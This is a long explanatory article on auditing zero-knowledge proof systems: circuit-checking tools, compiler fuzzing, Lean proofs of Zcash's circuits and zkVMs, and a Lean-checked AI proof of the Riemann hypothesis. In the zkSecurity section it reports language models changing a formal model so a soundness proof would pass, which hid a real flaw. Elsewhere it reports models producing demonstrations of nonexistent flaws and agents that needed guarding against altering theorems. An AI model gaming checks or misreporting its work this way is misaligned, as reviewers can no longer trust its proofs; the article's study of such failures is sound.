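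Machine-checked proofs handle change better than written reports do, if they stay connected to the code. StarkWare points out that when a change breaks a proof, Lean identifies what no longer holds. A theorem that the verifier hashes every claimed sum before drawing the relevant challenge would have failed after the June refactor. StarkWare's theorems about the constraints did not reveal the problem, because the refactor changed how the verifier handled the sums and could leave every theorem about the processor's instructions intact.

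## Six circuit-checking tools tested on 70 known flaws

Zcash's flaw was in a circuit, while Starknet's was in the code that verifies proofs. Later work usually sorts such flaws by the scheme in the 2024 survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, which divides a zero-knowledge system into four layers. Developers write a circuit, a compiler turns it into equations, a proof system creates and checks proofs about those equations, and application code acts on the result. The survey's 141 published flaws are spread very unevenly:

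| Layer | Published flaws | Reported in security audits |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99 | 86 |
| Compiler | 6 | 0 |
| Proof system | 23 | 7 |
| Integration with the application | 13 | 8 |
| All | 141 | 101 |

In 124 of the 141 cases, a prover could get a false statement accepted. All six compiler flaws came from public bug trackers rather than audits, so their small number may partly reflect where auditors looked.

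Auditors seem to have found most of the circuit flaws by reading code. Only five of the 75 audit reports that described flaws specific to zero-knowledge proofs mentioned a circuit-checking tool. These tools apply fixed procedures, and some can prove that a circuit has no flaw of a certain kind, which an AI auditor cannot do by reading. But their developers had mostly tested them on examples they chose themselves. In July 2026, Kolozyan and colleagues published a broader test, running six tools on 70 flaws that people had already found.

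### Patterns, solvers and altered witnesses

The simplest tools look for suspicious patterns in source code. Most of them work on Circom, a language in which the developer writes the witness generator and the constraints together. In Circom, `<==` assigns a value and adds a constraint, while `<--` only assigns the value. Circomspect, from Trail of Bits, searches for risky constructions such as `<--`. The method is fast even on large projects, but the constructions it flags are often harmless. Takahashi and colleagues point out that pattern-based tools flag even the sound "is zero" circuit, because it uses `<--` to record the inverse of its input.

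Picus, which its developers first called QED², instead checks whether one input can lead to two different outputs. Pailoor, Chen and colleagues, in *Automated Detection of Under-Constrained Circuits in Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, write this as a formula. If P(i, o) means that input i and output o satisfy the circuit's equations, the circuit is under-constrained when

∃ i, o₁, o₂ : P(i, o₁) ∧ P(i, o₂) ∧ o₁ ≠ o₂

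The formula is true if some input i satisfies the equations with two different outputs. Picus passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of conditions.

Their main example is a decoder, a circuit that takes a number x and should put 1 in slot number x and 0 in every other slot. With two slots, numbered 0 and 1, the faulty version has these equations:

- out₀ · x = 0
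- out₁ · (x − 1) = 0
- s = out₀ + out₁
- s · (s − 1) = 0

When x = 1, the first equation forces out₀ to be 0. The second holds for any out₁ because x − 1 is 0, and the last two require only that out₁ be 0 or 1. The circuit therefore accepts (0, 0) as well as the correct output, (0, 1). The repaired decoder uses an "is zero" circuit to set each slot.

Solvers are slow at this kind of arithmetic, so Picus first settles what it can by substitution. If s = 3x² + 2 and out = s² − 4, then x determines s and s determines out, so Picus doesn't need the solver. Pailoor and colleagues ran the tool on 163 circuits. It solved 70% of them, either by proving that the outputs were unique or by finding a counterexample, and gave no answer for the rest. It also found eight flaws that nobody had reported. Large circuits are a serious obstacle. In tests by Takahashi and colleagues, Picus found at most 23 of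 88 flaws, all in circuits with fewer than 100 constraints.

The paper's own tool, zkFuzz, uses fuzzing (automatic testing with many unusual inputs or changes) to alter the witness generator. A random change rarely satisfies all the equations, so zkFuzz scores each altered program by how far the equations are from balancing, then keeps and combines the best ones. It also draws half of its test values from the hundred numbers just below the prime, and nearly all the rest from 0 to 10, because mistakes in modular arithmetic tend to appear at the extremes. With some extra rules for common patterns such as division by zero, it needed at most 100 seconds to find over 90% of the flaws it eventually detected.

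*Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits* (Chaliasos, Al-Fath and Donaldson, 2025) describes a fuzzer built for a single library, zk-regex, which lets people prove that a hidden text matches a pattern. The fuzzer found 13 new bugs that the developers confirmed.

### Circuits with a unique but wrong output

The reward circuit described earlier allows only one output for each input and still accepts false statements. Takahashi and colleagues found another example in a circuit that transfers money between two accounts. The developers tried to reject transfers larger than the sender's balance with an `assert`. In Circom, an `assert` stops the honest witness generator when its condition fails, but it adds no equation to the circuit.

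Suppose the circuit's arithmetic is modulo 101 and the sender, who has 10 coins, tries to send 30. The honest program stops, but a dishonest prover can skip it and satisfy the equations directly, which gives the sender a new balance of 10 − 30 = −20, or 81 modulo 101. No other balance satisfies the equations, so Picus would correctly report that the output is unique, even though the sender has sent 30 coins and ended up with 81.

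About 55% of the flaws in the zkFuzz benchmark were of this type, with inputs on which the honest program stops but the constraints can still be satisfied. Another example was a whitelist circuit, which should accept only an approved address. It compared two addresses but enforced the result only with an `assert`, which adds no constraint, so the circuit's constraints accepted addresses that did not match.

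A better test is whether the constraints accept exactly the input and output pairs that the witness generator can produce. Stephens, Pailoor and Dillig (2025) developed the first automated way to verify this kind of consistency. CCC-Check, which estimates the values each variable can take, also checks for mismatches between the program and its constraints. In *Language-Agnostic Detection of Computation-Constraint Inconsistencies in ZKP Programs via Value Inference*, Kolozyan, Vandenbogaerde and colleagues (2025) report that earlier definitions of a circuit flaw did not cover 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities they found. The maintainers have since patched 13 of the 15, according to Microsoft's *Language-Agnostic Detection of Bugs in Zero-Knowledge Proof Programs*.

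Consistency checks also have a limit, because the program and the constraints can agree perfectly and both be wrong if the developer misunderstood what the circuit should do. For example, the developer might mark a value as private when it should be public. Comparing the program with the constraints cannot reveal this design error, because neither contains the information about what the developer should have written.

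### Results on the 70 flaws

Kolozyan and colleagues started with the 29 Circom flaws in the 2024 survey's dataset and added severe ones from audit reports and public disclosures. They tested all six open-source Circom tools that could run without human interaction, including Circomspect, Ecne and CIVER, which tries to prove properties of a circuit with a solver. They ran each tool on the vulnerable code alone and then on the original project, with a limit of 600 seconds per run. Fourteen of the projects no longer compiled, so the second test covers 56 of the 70 flaws. They counted a detection only if the tool's output identified the known flaw, and two authors read the output when the reported location was different.

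At least one tool found 32 of the 70 flaws in isolated code (45.7%) and 11 of the 56 in whole projects (19.6%). The results varied a great deal with the cause:

| Cause | What went wrong | Found in isolated code | Found in whole projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input constraints | The circuit never checks that an input has the expected form | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Wrong translation of logic | The equations do not express the intended rule | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
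| Unsafe reuse | A developer uses an existing circuit outside its assumptions | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Assigned but unconstrained | The program computes a value that no equation enforces | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Circuit design | The plan for the circuit is wrong | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Field arithmetic | Numbers wrap around unexpectedly | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Departure from the specification | The circuit does not follow its written description | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
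| Other programming errors | Various | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The two overall percentages exaggerate the difference between isolated code and whole projects, because they cover different flaws. Fourteen flaws could be tested only in isolated code, because their projects no longer compiled, and the tools found 12 of them. On the 56 flaws that could be tested both ways, the drop was still large, from 20 found in isolated code (36%) to 11 in whole projects (20%). Of these 56, the tools found 14 only in isolated code and five only in whole projects.

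Together, the six tools found 32 flaws in isolated code, 12 of which were each found by only one tool. CIVER found 20. It stopped with an error on 26 of the 70 circuits and ran out of time on 14, so it found the flaw in two thirds of the 30 circuits it finished. Better engineering and faster solvers might improve its results considerably without changing what it looks for.

They would not help with design errors, all six of which the tools missed both times. Some tools, including CIVER, let the user write conditions that a circuit should meet, but Kolozyan and colleagues used only modes that need no such annotations. A team that wrote its own conditions might find more, but only if it thought of the right ones, and the developer who made the design error may not be the best person to write them.

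These scores depend heavily on the test. Circomspect found only one of the 70 flaws here, but 63 of 88 in the study by Takahashi and colleagues. That study included only flaws that at least one of the tested tools had flagged, so it left out any that they all missed. Kolozyan and colleagues took their 70 from audits and disclosures, where people had found many flaws that no automatic tool could detect. They note that tools generally did worse than in their developers' own papers. The 70-flaw test probably gives a better idea of how many serious flaws would remain after a team had run the tools.

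They did not measure false alarms, although they found Ecne and Circomspect much noisier than the others on real code. Takahashi and colleagues did count them. Circomspect made 63 correct detections and 74 false ones, and ZKAP, another pattern-based tool, made 43 correct and 41 false. Picus and zkFuzz raised no false alarms. Developers therefore have to choose between tools that raise many alarms for people to sort through and tools that are reliable when they report something but often report nothing.

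The test covered only Circom. AI auditors found their best-known flaws in Orchard, OpenVM and Starknet, which use other languages, so these six tools could not have checked that code. To test an AI auditor fairly in the same way, researchers would need flaws that became public after the model's training or that they had planted themselves.

### What practitioners use and expect

Kolozyan and colleagues contacted 200 practitioners for their survey, mostly through personal channels, and received 48 replies, from 36 developers and 12 auditors. Interactive language models were the most popular kind of tool among both auditors (83%) and developers (85%). Manual review was almost as common, at 83% for auditors and 79% for developers. The auditors' percentages are based on at most 12 people, so one answer can shift them by eight points or more.

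The respondents said which kinds of flaw they considered hard to find by hand, and which they thought tools covered adequately. Here "tools" includes language models:

| Kind of flaw | Hard to find by hand | Adequately covered by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Under-constrained circuits | 72% | 70% |
| Arithmetic errors | 44% | 78% |
| Constraints that do not match the program's meaning | 53% | 30% |
| Errors in the proof system | 60% | 15% |
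| Fiat–Shamir errors | 44% | 25% |
| Misuse of cryptographic building blocks | 33% | 12% |
| Integration with other systems | 26% | 5% |

The respondents seem too confident that tools catch under-constrained circuits. Most of the 70 test flaws were of this general type, and the six tools together missed more than half of them even in isolated code. The respondents may have been thinking of the simplest cases, in which a value has no constraint at all, or of the help they get from language models. Either way, a developer who believes that tools catch missing constraints may look for them less carefully.

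Respondents trusted language models much less for reasoning about circuits and proof systems than for bounded tasks such as analysing ordinary application code, confirming a reported flaw or writing a proof of concept. Their greater trust in models to write proofs of concept is surprising, since zkSecurity found that models produced working demonstrations of flaws that did not exist. The low trust in circuit-level reasoning may be out of date. The paper does not date the survey, and many answers could predate Hornby's discovery of the Orchard flaw in late May.

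More than 80% of both groups expected AI auditing to outperform three quarters of security researchers within three years. Many respondents already use the models every day, so they have some basis for the forecast, but the survey question did not distinguish between finding design errors and finding familiar errors faster. A similar share were at least somewhat concerned about the trusted computing base of formal verification tools. Both groups most often named automated formal verification as the kind of tool they most lacked.

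### False witnesses and the compilers

A circuit checker examines only the circuit it receives. If a compiler or prover later loses one of the equations, the system can be unsound even though the circuit is correct. *Lie to Me* (Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues, August 2026) tested for this with a tool called LIEZZ. It covers four toolchains (Circom, Corset, gnark and Noir), including their compilers, standard libraries and the programs that produce or check proofs.

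LIEZZ generates a small program and runs it on two inputs that give different outputs. It then builds a false witness from the first run's input and the second run's output. The program always gives the same output for the same input, so this combination must be wrong, and a correct toolchain must reject it. Testers commonly need to know the right answer before they can recognise a wrong one, and this method avoids that difficulty.

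The intermediate values are harder to choose. If they are random, the witness will probably violate some unrelated equation, and the missing equation will go unnoticed. LIEZZ therefore changes only one use of one input, which keeps the two runs similar, and mixes their intermediate values in several ways.

One of the programs that exposed a flaw in Noir multiplied a fixed point on an elliptic curve by its input. Multiplying by 0 gives a special point, which Noir marks by setting a flag to 1. The program returned 123 if the flag was 1 and 42 if it was 0. LIEZZ combined two honest runs as follows:

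| | Input | Point | Flag | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First honest run | 1 | Ordinary | 0 | 42 |
| Second honest run | 0 | Special | 1 | 123 |
| False witness | 1 | Ordinary | 1 | 123 |

Noir accepted the false witness because no equation connected the flag with the point. The developers have fixed this.

Watzinger and colleagues found 13 bugs, seven of which affected soundness. They found six of the seven when a toolchain accepted a false witness, and the other first appeared as a crash. One of the Noir bugs earned a $70,000 bounty. The developers have fixed six of the seven, and the remaining one, in Corset, affects a part not used in production. The 2024 survey had only six compiler flaws, at least partly because people had not been looking for them.

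Even a perfect circuit checker would have missed two of the bugs. Circom's prover changed a sign while converting correct equations to another format, and Noir's prover dropped constraints from correct intermediate code.

To see how reliable LIEZZ was, Watzinger and colleagues ran it again on old versions of the software, ten times for each flaw and for up to seven days each time. These are the results for the five flaws that false witnesses had originally exposed and that developers had since fixed:

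| Toolchain | Flaw | Successful runs | Median time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noir | Constraints lost in conversion | 10 of 10 | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| gnark | Missing constraints in curve multiplication | 10 of 10 | 4 hours 9 minutes |
| Noir | Unconstrained flag | 9 of 10 | About 3 days |
| Corset | Missing constraints after a return statement | 1 of 10 | 6.5 days |
| Circom | Sign error in conversion | 0 of 10 | None |

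A week of testing without a finding would have been strong evidence that the first two flaws were absent, but almost no evidence that the last two were. Watzinger and colleagues also ran Circuzz, an older tool that tests only honest runs, for the same length of time. It exposed none of these soundness failures. It detected the sign error once, but only because the error also made the prover reject valid witnesses.

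LIEZZ misses the soundness failure caused by the bug that first appeared as a crash. The bug makes the compiler remove certain conversions between number types before the program runs. Both of LIEZZ's "honest" runs use this altered program, so they agree with the faulty constraints. Revealing the failure would require comparing the compiled program with the source, using a separate implementation of the language.

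### A language model that proposes mutations

AI can also suggest where a mechanical search should look. *zkCraft* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for Circom. It gives a language model a short piece of code containing a `<--` assignment and the prime used in the circuit's arithmetic. The model proposes five replacement expressions that favour extreme values such as 0 or the prime minus 1. The tool discards any that aren't valid code and uses random values if none remain.

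A mechanical search then looks for a witness that satisfies the circuit's constraints but gives a different output. The model plays no part in determining whether something is a flaw, so a bad suggestion wastes computing time but should not create a false report. This resembles AI theorem proving in Lean, where a model can propose anything and the kernel accepts or rejects it. It also avoids the main problem with AI-written proofs of concept, because the model cannot disable the check on its work.

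The published evidence that the language model helps is not reliable, however. Fu and colleagues report that zkCraft found 88 flaws in two hours, compared with an average of 84.6 without the model. But their results without the model, given for four points in time, have exactly the same averages and standard deviations as those Takahashi and colleagues had published for zkFuzz without its special treatment of division by zero. The results for removing four other parts of zkCraft also match those for removing four unrelated parts of zkFuzz. Separate experiments on different tools would almost never produce such a match.

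The paper has other signs of careless preparation. It gives zkCraft's total as 88 flaws in one table and 92 in another. It also includes a statement that the tables "must remain unchanged per your instruction", which looks like a remnant of a conversation with a language model. The tool's mechanical check can protect a developer from a false bug report, but it doesn't verify the results reported in the paper. The idea behind the tool may still be sound, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out whether its model contributes anything.

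## The machine-checked proofs of Zcash's repaired circuit

After the Orchard repair, Zcash's developers wanted a proof that no other equation was missing, not just another search that found nothing. zkSecurity wrote such a proof in Lean during its one-week audit in June 2026. In July, Project Tachyon, one of the teams that develop Zcash, announced a larger effort for Ironwood, the pool that replaced Orchard.

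A Lean proof is about a formal model, but Zcash's network runs a circuit written in Rust. The value of both Zcash proofs therefore depends on how closely the model matches the Rust code. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, calls the gap between model and code a common problem with verification tools.

### Four ways to build a formal model

Kolozyan and colleagues distinguish four ways to obtain a model, and each leaves something unproved:

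| Method | Where the model comes from | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic extraction | A tool records the constraints as the real code creates them | The extraction tool |
| Translation through a compiler | Software converts the source code step by step into the proof assistant's language | Every step of the conversion |
| Writing by hand | A person or an AI system rewrites the circuit | That the copy matches the original |
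| Construction inside the proof assistant | Developers write the original circuit there and prove it correct | Whatever turns that circuit into running code |

Extraction stays closest to the running system. Circuit code calls library functions that add equations, and an extractor intercepts these calls and writes the equations out in Lean. OpenVM's proofs use this method. It produces a flat list of equations without the structure of the source code, so the proofs are longer and harder to reuse. But if the code omits an equation, the Lean model omits it too. If someone had extracted Orchard's old circuit, the base in the multiplication loop would have appeared in Lean as a free value, and a proof that the loop multiplies g should have failed. Halva, a tool described in Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025), could already export constraints from Halo 2, the system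 behind Orchard.

Translation keeps more of the source's structure but adds more software to the trusted computing base. RISC Zero's developers write their circuits in a domain-specific language, Zirgen, and Nethermind's *Towards Formal Verification of the First RISC-V zkVM* describes proofs about an intermediate form that Zirgen's compiler produces. Other tools translate ordinary Rust code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes converting production cryptographic code into Lean, where AI systems write the proofs. Lean's kernel checks those proofs, but if the translation is faulty, the theorem proved could be about the wrong program.

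Such a translator is also hard to prove correct. Kolozyan and colleagues point out that nobody has a complete formal description of what Rust programs mean, so there is no full standard to check a translator against. The translators also handle only part of the language. They treat embedded machine instructions and some other hand-optimised code as a black box, which leaves out much of the code in a fast prover.

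A more demanding approach is to model the compiled program, so that nobody has to trust the compiler. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) did this for the library behind the messaging service Signal. People still have to trust the specifications and processor description that the proofs rely on, which run to about 26,000 lines.

A hand-written model can have whatever structure makes the proof easiest, and it can cover code that no tool can translate. The security company CertiK, for example, rewrote the circuit logic of a zkVM called zkWasm in Rocq, another proof assistant. A hand-written model also needs separate evidence, usually from tests, that it matches the real code. A person or AI model copying a circuit can correct a mistake without noticing, and then prove the corrected version.

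Clean, zkSecurity's framework in Lean, lets developers build a circuit inside the proof assistant. They then don't need a separate copy of the circuit, but they do have to rewrite any existing one. Some projects combine methods. The latest work on SP1, for example, extracts constraints from the existing code and expresses them in Clean.

### An earlier model that left no room for the flaw

Orchard had been modelled in Lean, apparently before Hornby found the missing constraint. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* describes six collections of proofs, from the elliptic curves at the bottom of the stack to components of Halo 2 at the top. Lean's kernel accepted all the proofs, and they contain no gaps.

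One theorem states that double-and-add with a variable base gives the same result as ordinary multiplication. The routine with the missing equation uses this method, and the article presents the theorem as connecting the circuit to its specification. But the article describes a computation, not a set of cells that a dishonest prover fills in. This suggests that the model is a function that takes the base as an argument, in which case every step automatically uses the same correct base.

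In the earlier example with ordinary numbers, the prover cheated by entering 10 as the base instead of 5. A function that receives 5 as its base gives the prover no place to enter 10. The theorem is correct, and it would still be correct no matter how many equations were missing from the Rust code.

Another theorem concerns nullifiers, the serial numbers that prevent double spending. It states that two notes with the same nullifier under the same nullifier key also have the same commitment. The article calls this the formal proof of double-spend prevention, but preventing double spending requires the converse, that one note cannot have two different nullifiers. The theorem also assumes a fixed key, while the Orchard flaw let a spender change it.

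The article clearly lists its axioms in a table of 15 entries. It is less clear about how the model differs from the Rust code, and a reader who saw only that Lean had verified Orchard's scalar multiplication would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### zkSecurity's proofs in Clean

The model zkSecurity built in June covers Orchard's main circuit, the Action circuit, and every component it uses. Two consultants carried out the audit for the Tachyon Foundation and spent a substantial part of the week on the formalization, which they call the audit's most significant outcome.

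The proofs establish both soundness and completeness. A soundness theorem alone could be vacuous, since a mistake in the model might make two equations contradictory, so that no witness satisfies them. The completeness proof rules this out by showing that the model accepts honest payments.

The proofs contain no gaps and add one axiom, which gives the number of points on Pallas, the elliptic curve that Orchard uses. The earlier Lean model needed the same axiom. According to its description, proving it would require an algorithm that Lean's mathematical library lacked, but Zcash's developers had confirmed the number with other software. zkSecurity calls the axiom benign, which is reasonable because anyone can recompute the number.

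The limits that zkSecurity describes are more serious. Clean is designed for building circuits from scratch, but the network still runs the Halo 2 version, so zkSecurity's model is in effect a hand-written copy. Language models helped translate the circuit and were strongly instructed to follow the source, but nothing mechanically connects the result to the Rust code. zkSecurity acknowledges that it could have accidentally formalized a different circuit from the one Orchard uses.

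The two systems also represent circuits differently. Halo 2 lays out values in a table, and an equation applies only to rows where the developer has switched it on. If a loop stops one row early, the values in the last row are unconstrained. zkSecurity lists this as a recurring danger in Halo 2. Clean uses plain constraints and a single sequence of values, so someone translating a loop could easily apply the equation to every step, including one the real circuit misses.

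zkSecurity's staff reviewed and co-wrote the most important specification, the one for the whole circuit, but people did not write or review all the specifications for its components. The staff believe the process would very probably have exposed any soundness gap in the circuit as a whole. This is plausible, because a missing equation normally stops the proof and forces someone to investigate. But a language model that cannot finish a proof may instead change the model of the circuit, and this happened at least once.

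Translating the unrepaired circuit with the same instructions would be a direct test. If the soundness proof repeatedly failed at the multiplication routine, zkSecurity's confidence would have better support. If the language model supplied the missing equation on its own, the method would be much less useful for finding this kind of flaw.

### The empty-message flaw

Orchard uses a hash function called Sinsemilla, which starts from a fixed curve point Q. It divides the message into chunks of ten bits, and each chunk m selects a fixed point S(m). For every chunk, the function doubles its running total and adds the selected point. A message with two chunks, m₁ and m₂, therefore gives

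2(2Q + S(m₁)) + S(m₂) = 4Q + 2S(m₁) + S(m₂)

For an empty message there is nothing to add, so the result should be Q. But the Rust library enforces the steps with equations that apply only to the rows for message chunks, and an empty message has no such rows. The circuit still fixes the result's x-coordinate, but a dishonest prover can choose the y-coordinate. zkSecurity confirmed this with a proof of concept against the real library, which returned a point with Q's x-coordinate and the opposite y-coordinate.

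zkSecurity rated the flaw medium. Orchard never hashes an empty message, and programs that use only the x-coordinate are also safe. The recommended repair fixes the y-coordinate in the same way as the x-coordinate, or else rejects empty messages. It leaves the equations in Orchard's circuit unchanged, so it should not require another hard fork.

The Clean model does not contain this flaw. When the language models translated the routine, the empty case blocked the soundness proof, so they required the message to be a list of length n + 1. Since n is a natural number, the list always has at least one entry, and the proof then succeeded.

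A simpler circuit shows how such a small change affects a theorem. Suppose a circuit adds up a list of numbers by keeping a running total. One equation sets the total to the first number, another adds each later number, and a third requires the output to equal the final total.

| List | Equations that apply | Outputs the circuit accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 2 | t₁ = 4, t₂ = t₁ + 1, t₃ = t₂ + 2, out = t₃ | 7 |
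| 4 | t₁ = 4, out = t₁ | 4 |
| Empty | None | Any number |

The circuit accepts an output of 100 for an empty list, so the statement "for every list of n numbers, the output is their sum" is false. If "n" is changed to "n + 1", the statement is true and Lean can verify it. The circuit still has the flaw, but the new statement excludes the empty list, which is the only list that reveals it.

The usual warning signs are absent. The proof has no gap, the axioms are harmless, and the theorem is not vacuous, since it covers infinitely many lists. An automatic search for contradictory assumptions would find none. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have to notice the "+ 1" and know that the Rust function accepts an empty list. SP1's proof for a jump instruction had a similar problem, because one of its assumptions excluded every case in which a bug mattered.

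Restricting the message was not necessarily wrong, since Orchard never needs the empty case. A human engineer who knew this might have done the same and written a note about it. The restriction also offers some protection inside Lean, because any modelled circuit that calls the hash routine must supply a list with at least one entry. The end-to-end theorem for Orchard therefore holds without a theorem about empty messages.

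The danger is greater for other projects that use the same public library. A developer who heard that Sinsemilla had a machine-checked soundness proof might pass it an empty message and rely on the y-coordinate. The failed proof was a clue to the flaw, but the language models removed that clue by changing the formal model. zkSecurity's AI auditor, zkao, did flag the problem during the audit.

zkao also flagged a trap in another multiplication routine. A developer can create one secret number and pass it to two multiplications, expecting both to use it, but no equation requires them to. zkSecurity built a demonstration in which one multiplication used 5 and the other used 11. Orchard does not rely on the two being equal, so its code is safe. Still, a translator could naturally represent the number as one shared value in Lean, and would then prove a guarantee that the Rust routine does not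 give.

### The Ironwood proof

On 7 July, Zcash's founder, Zooko Wilcox, said that Project Tachyon was close to a mathematical proof that the latest shielded pools had no undetectable counterfeiting bugs, according to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026). Project Tachyon said that AI-assisted proof writing had cut years of work to a few weeks. This is believable, because zkSecurity produced a first version during a one-week audit, but much of the remaining work is reviewing specifications, which a faster prover does not speed up.

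The Ironwood proof contains more than 2,700 theorems and concerns balance integrity, a property about counterfeiting, not privacy. A system could prevent all counterfeiting and still reveal who paid whom, and a guarantee about the total money supply would not by itself rule out theft.

According to Zcash's documentation (2026), Ironwood "runs a formally verified Orchard circuit". When the pool opened on 28 July, Sean Bowe, whom The Block describes as a Zcash co-founder, made a broader claim that a correct circuit alone would not justify. He said that soundness of the proof system would have been great on its own, but that the teams had eliminated every source of undetectable counterfeiting from the protocol.

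One additional requirement is that the amounts in a payment balance even though they are hidden. According to the description of the earlier Lean model, Orchard represents an amount v by a commitment

C = vV + rR

where V and R are fixed curve points and r is a random number that hides v. Commitments can be added together. If a payment spends 10 coins and creates notes worth 7 and 3, the amounts cancel (10 − 7 − 3 = 0) and only a multiple of R remains. The payer then signs the transaction with a key that works only if the V part has disappeared. The network can thus confirm the balance without seeing any of the amounts.

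This protection works only if nobody can find the multiple of R that equals V. If a forger knew that V = 6R, an extra coin would look like six units of randomness. Mathematicians have not proved that finding this multiple is infeasible, so a proof against counterfeiting has to assume it. The proof also needs assumptions about hash functions, because a forger who could find two notes with the same commitment could swap one for the other.

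Such assumptions need careful wording in Lean. Any hash that compresses its input must give some different inputs the same hash. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, there are 49 pairs of numbers but only seven possible single-number hashes, so many pairs must share one. An axiom stating that different inputs always have different hashes would therefore be false, and would make every later theorem worthless. The description of the earlier Orchard model names its collision axioms but doesn't give their exact wording, so readers would have to examine the code to rule out this error.

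A Lean proof can avoid the problem by showing what a collision would give an attacker. The earlier model includes a proof that two different messages of equal length with the same Sinsemilla hash would reveal a relation between the fixed points. Cryptographers believe nobody can find such a relation in practice, but the theorem does not rule out collisions.

Errors outside the cryptography can also cause counterfeiting. Runtime Verification's *Grant Application* proposes to verify the code that adds and subtracts amounts in Zebra, one of Zcash's node programs, and warns that a bug there could create or destroy coins. Such a bug would not necessarily contradict Bowe, who spoke only of undetectable counterfeiting. The Block mentions a comparison with Bitcoin, where a bug in 2010 created 184 billion counterfeit coins. People noticed immediately because Bitcoin's amounts are public.

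The proof's connection to the running code matters as much as its coverage. In its 14 July report, zkSecurity said it was working with the Tachyon Foundation to remove both main limits of its June model. The new version was to include a mechanical check that the model matches Halo 2's constraints, and people were to review the specifications and permitted inputs of every component. These changes should prevent another case like the empty message, because the mechanical check would expose any difference between the model's constraints and the code's, and a reviewer of the permitted inputs would see the "+ 1".

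Neither The Block's account of the launch nor Zcash's one-line description states whether the finished proof met these goals. An auditor has also written a review of Ironwood's verification. zkSecurity's news digest describes the review as covering the point where the Lean proofs meet the Rust code, and adds that "the usual 'proved' still needs checking". That connection is the right place for the remaining doubt, since Lean's kernel cannot check it unless someone first expresses both sides in Lean.

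### Partial proofs of zkVMs

Ironwood's circuit has one fixed purpose. A zkVM is harder to verify because it has to run any program, and Kolozyan and colleagues found in July 2026 that none had an end-to-end proof. They divide the task into several goals:

| Goal | State of the work in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| The constraints allow only correct processor steps | Proofs for instructions of several zkVMs |
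| The same for special-purpose circuits | Proofs for a few individual circuits |
| Nobody can forge a proof without a valid witness | Lean libraries of basic results, not connected to production code |
| The verifier's code rejects invalid proofs | Partial result for the blockchain ZKsync Era |
| The constraints accept every correct run | Proofs for circuits written in Clean |
| The witness generator produces acceptable values | Clean and a research prototype |
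| The prover always produces an acceptable proof | No effort listed |

The ZKsync result shows that a system can be insecure even when one of its components has been verified. Researchers proved that the verifier program on the blockchain matches its specification, but nobody had proved that the specification would reject false statements. If the specification accepted a false statement, the program would accept it too.

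A broad announcement can obscure such limits. When Succinct, the company behind SP1, announced SP1's formal verification, the Ethereum Foundation compared the claims with the code. Nethermind had agreed to prove only the soundness of arithmetic and logic instructions, while Succinct had taken on the jump and memory instructions itself. The work assumed that SP1's memory was consistent, that its chips were correctly linked, and that some of its lookup tables were right. Succinct had disclosed these assumptions in its announcement, but anyone who read only the headline would have missed them.

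Simplifying one component can also create more proof work elsewhere. Some zkVMs replace complicated equations with lookups in large tables. This makes the constraints easier to verify, but people then have to prove that the tables contain the right values and that the lookup method is secure. According to Kolozyan and colleagues, these lookup methods and the memory checks remain almost entirely unverified.

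Some zkVMs can now automatically generate special-purpose circuits from code that a program runs often. The set of circuits therefore keeps changing, so researchers cannot verify each one by hand. Kolozyan and colleagues suggest having software prove that each generated circuit does the same thing as the instructions it replaces. Those instructions then serve as the specification, provided that someone has already verified them.

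AI has made the proofs themselves easier to produce. In its August work on OpenVM's hash circuits, Axiom let agents run for long periods and used Lean's comparator to stop them from altering the theorems. In zkSecurity's June model, language models had also helped write the circuit and some of the specifications, so someone would have had to review those before a comparator could protect them.

Proofs also have to be updated as the code changes. Some zkVMs have several major releases a year, and several of the proofs in the survey concern code that developers have since abandoned. RISC Zero runs the circuit checker Picus automatically when its code changes, but Picus checks a much narrower property than a full Lean proof would. Kolozyan and colleagues consider AI-generated proofs a poor fit for this kind of continuous checking. Keeping the proof current is easier for Zcash, because any change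 to its circuit's constraints requires a hard fork, and the developers can update the proof then.

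## AI-written mathematics checked in Lean

A theorem about numbers, unlike Zcash's proofs, doesn't have to match running code, so once Lean has accepted a proof, people mainly need to check the formal statement. In November 2026, mathematicians relied on this to judge a proof that none of them could read.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), which would take about a century to read at ten pages every working day.

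The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. It worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or depends on a bug in the checker.

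### Reading the statement

Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that, for every complex number s other than 1 and the negative even integers, if ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function, ζ, encodes information about the primes. Mathematicians have long known that it is zero at the negative even integers, so the hypothesis concerns only its other zeros. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value at every input, so Mathlib assigns one there and excludes that point from the statement.

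A reader has to confirm that each condition belongs. Small changes have very different effects:

| Change to the statement | Effect | Could Lean accept a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Forget to exclude −2, −4, −6, … | False, because ζ(−2) = 0 | No |
| Also exclude 0 | None, because ζ(0) is not 0 | Only a proof of the real hypothesis |
| Conclude that the real part is less than 1 | A theorem from 1896 | Yes |
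| Consider only s with real part above 1 | Vacuous, because ζ has no zeros there | Yes |

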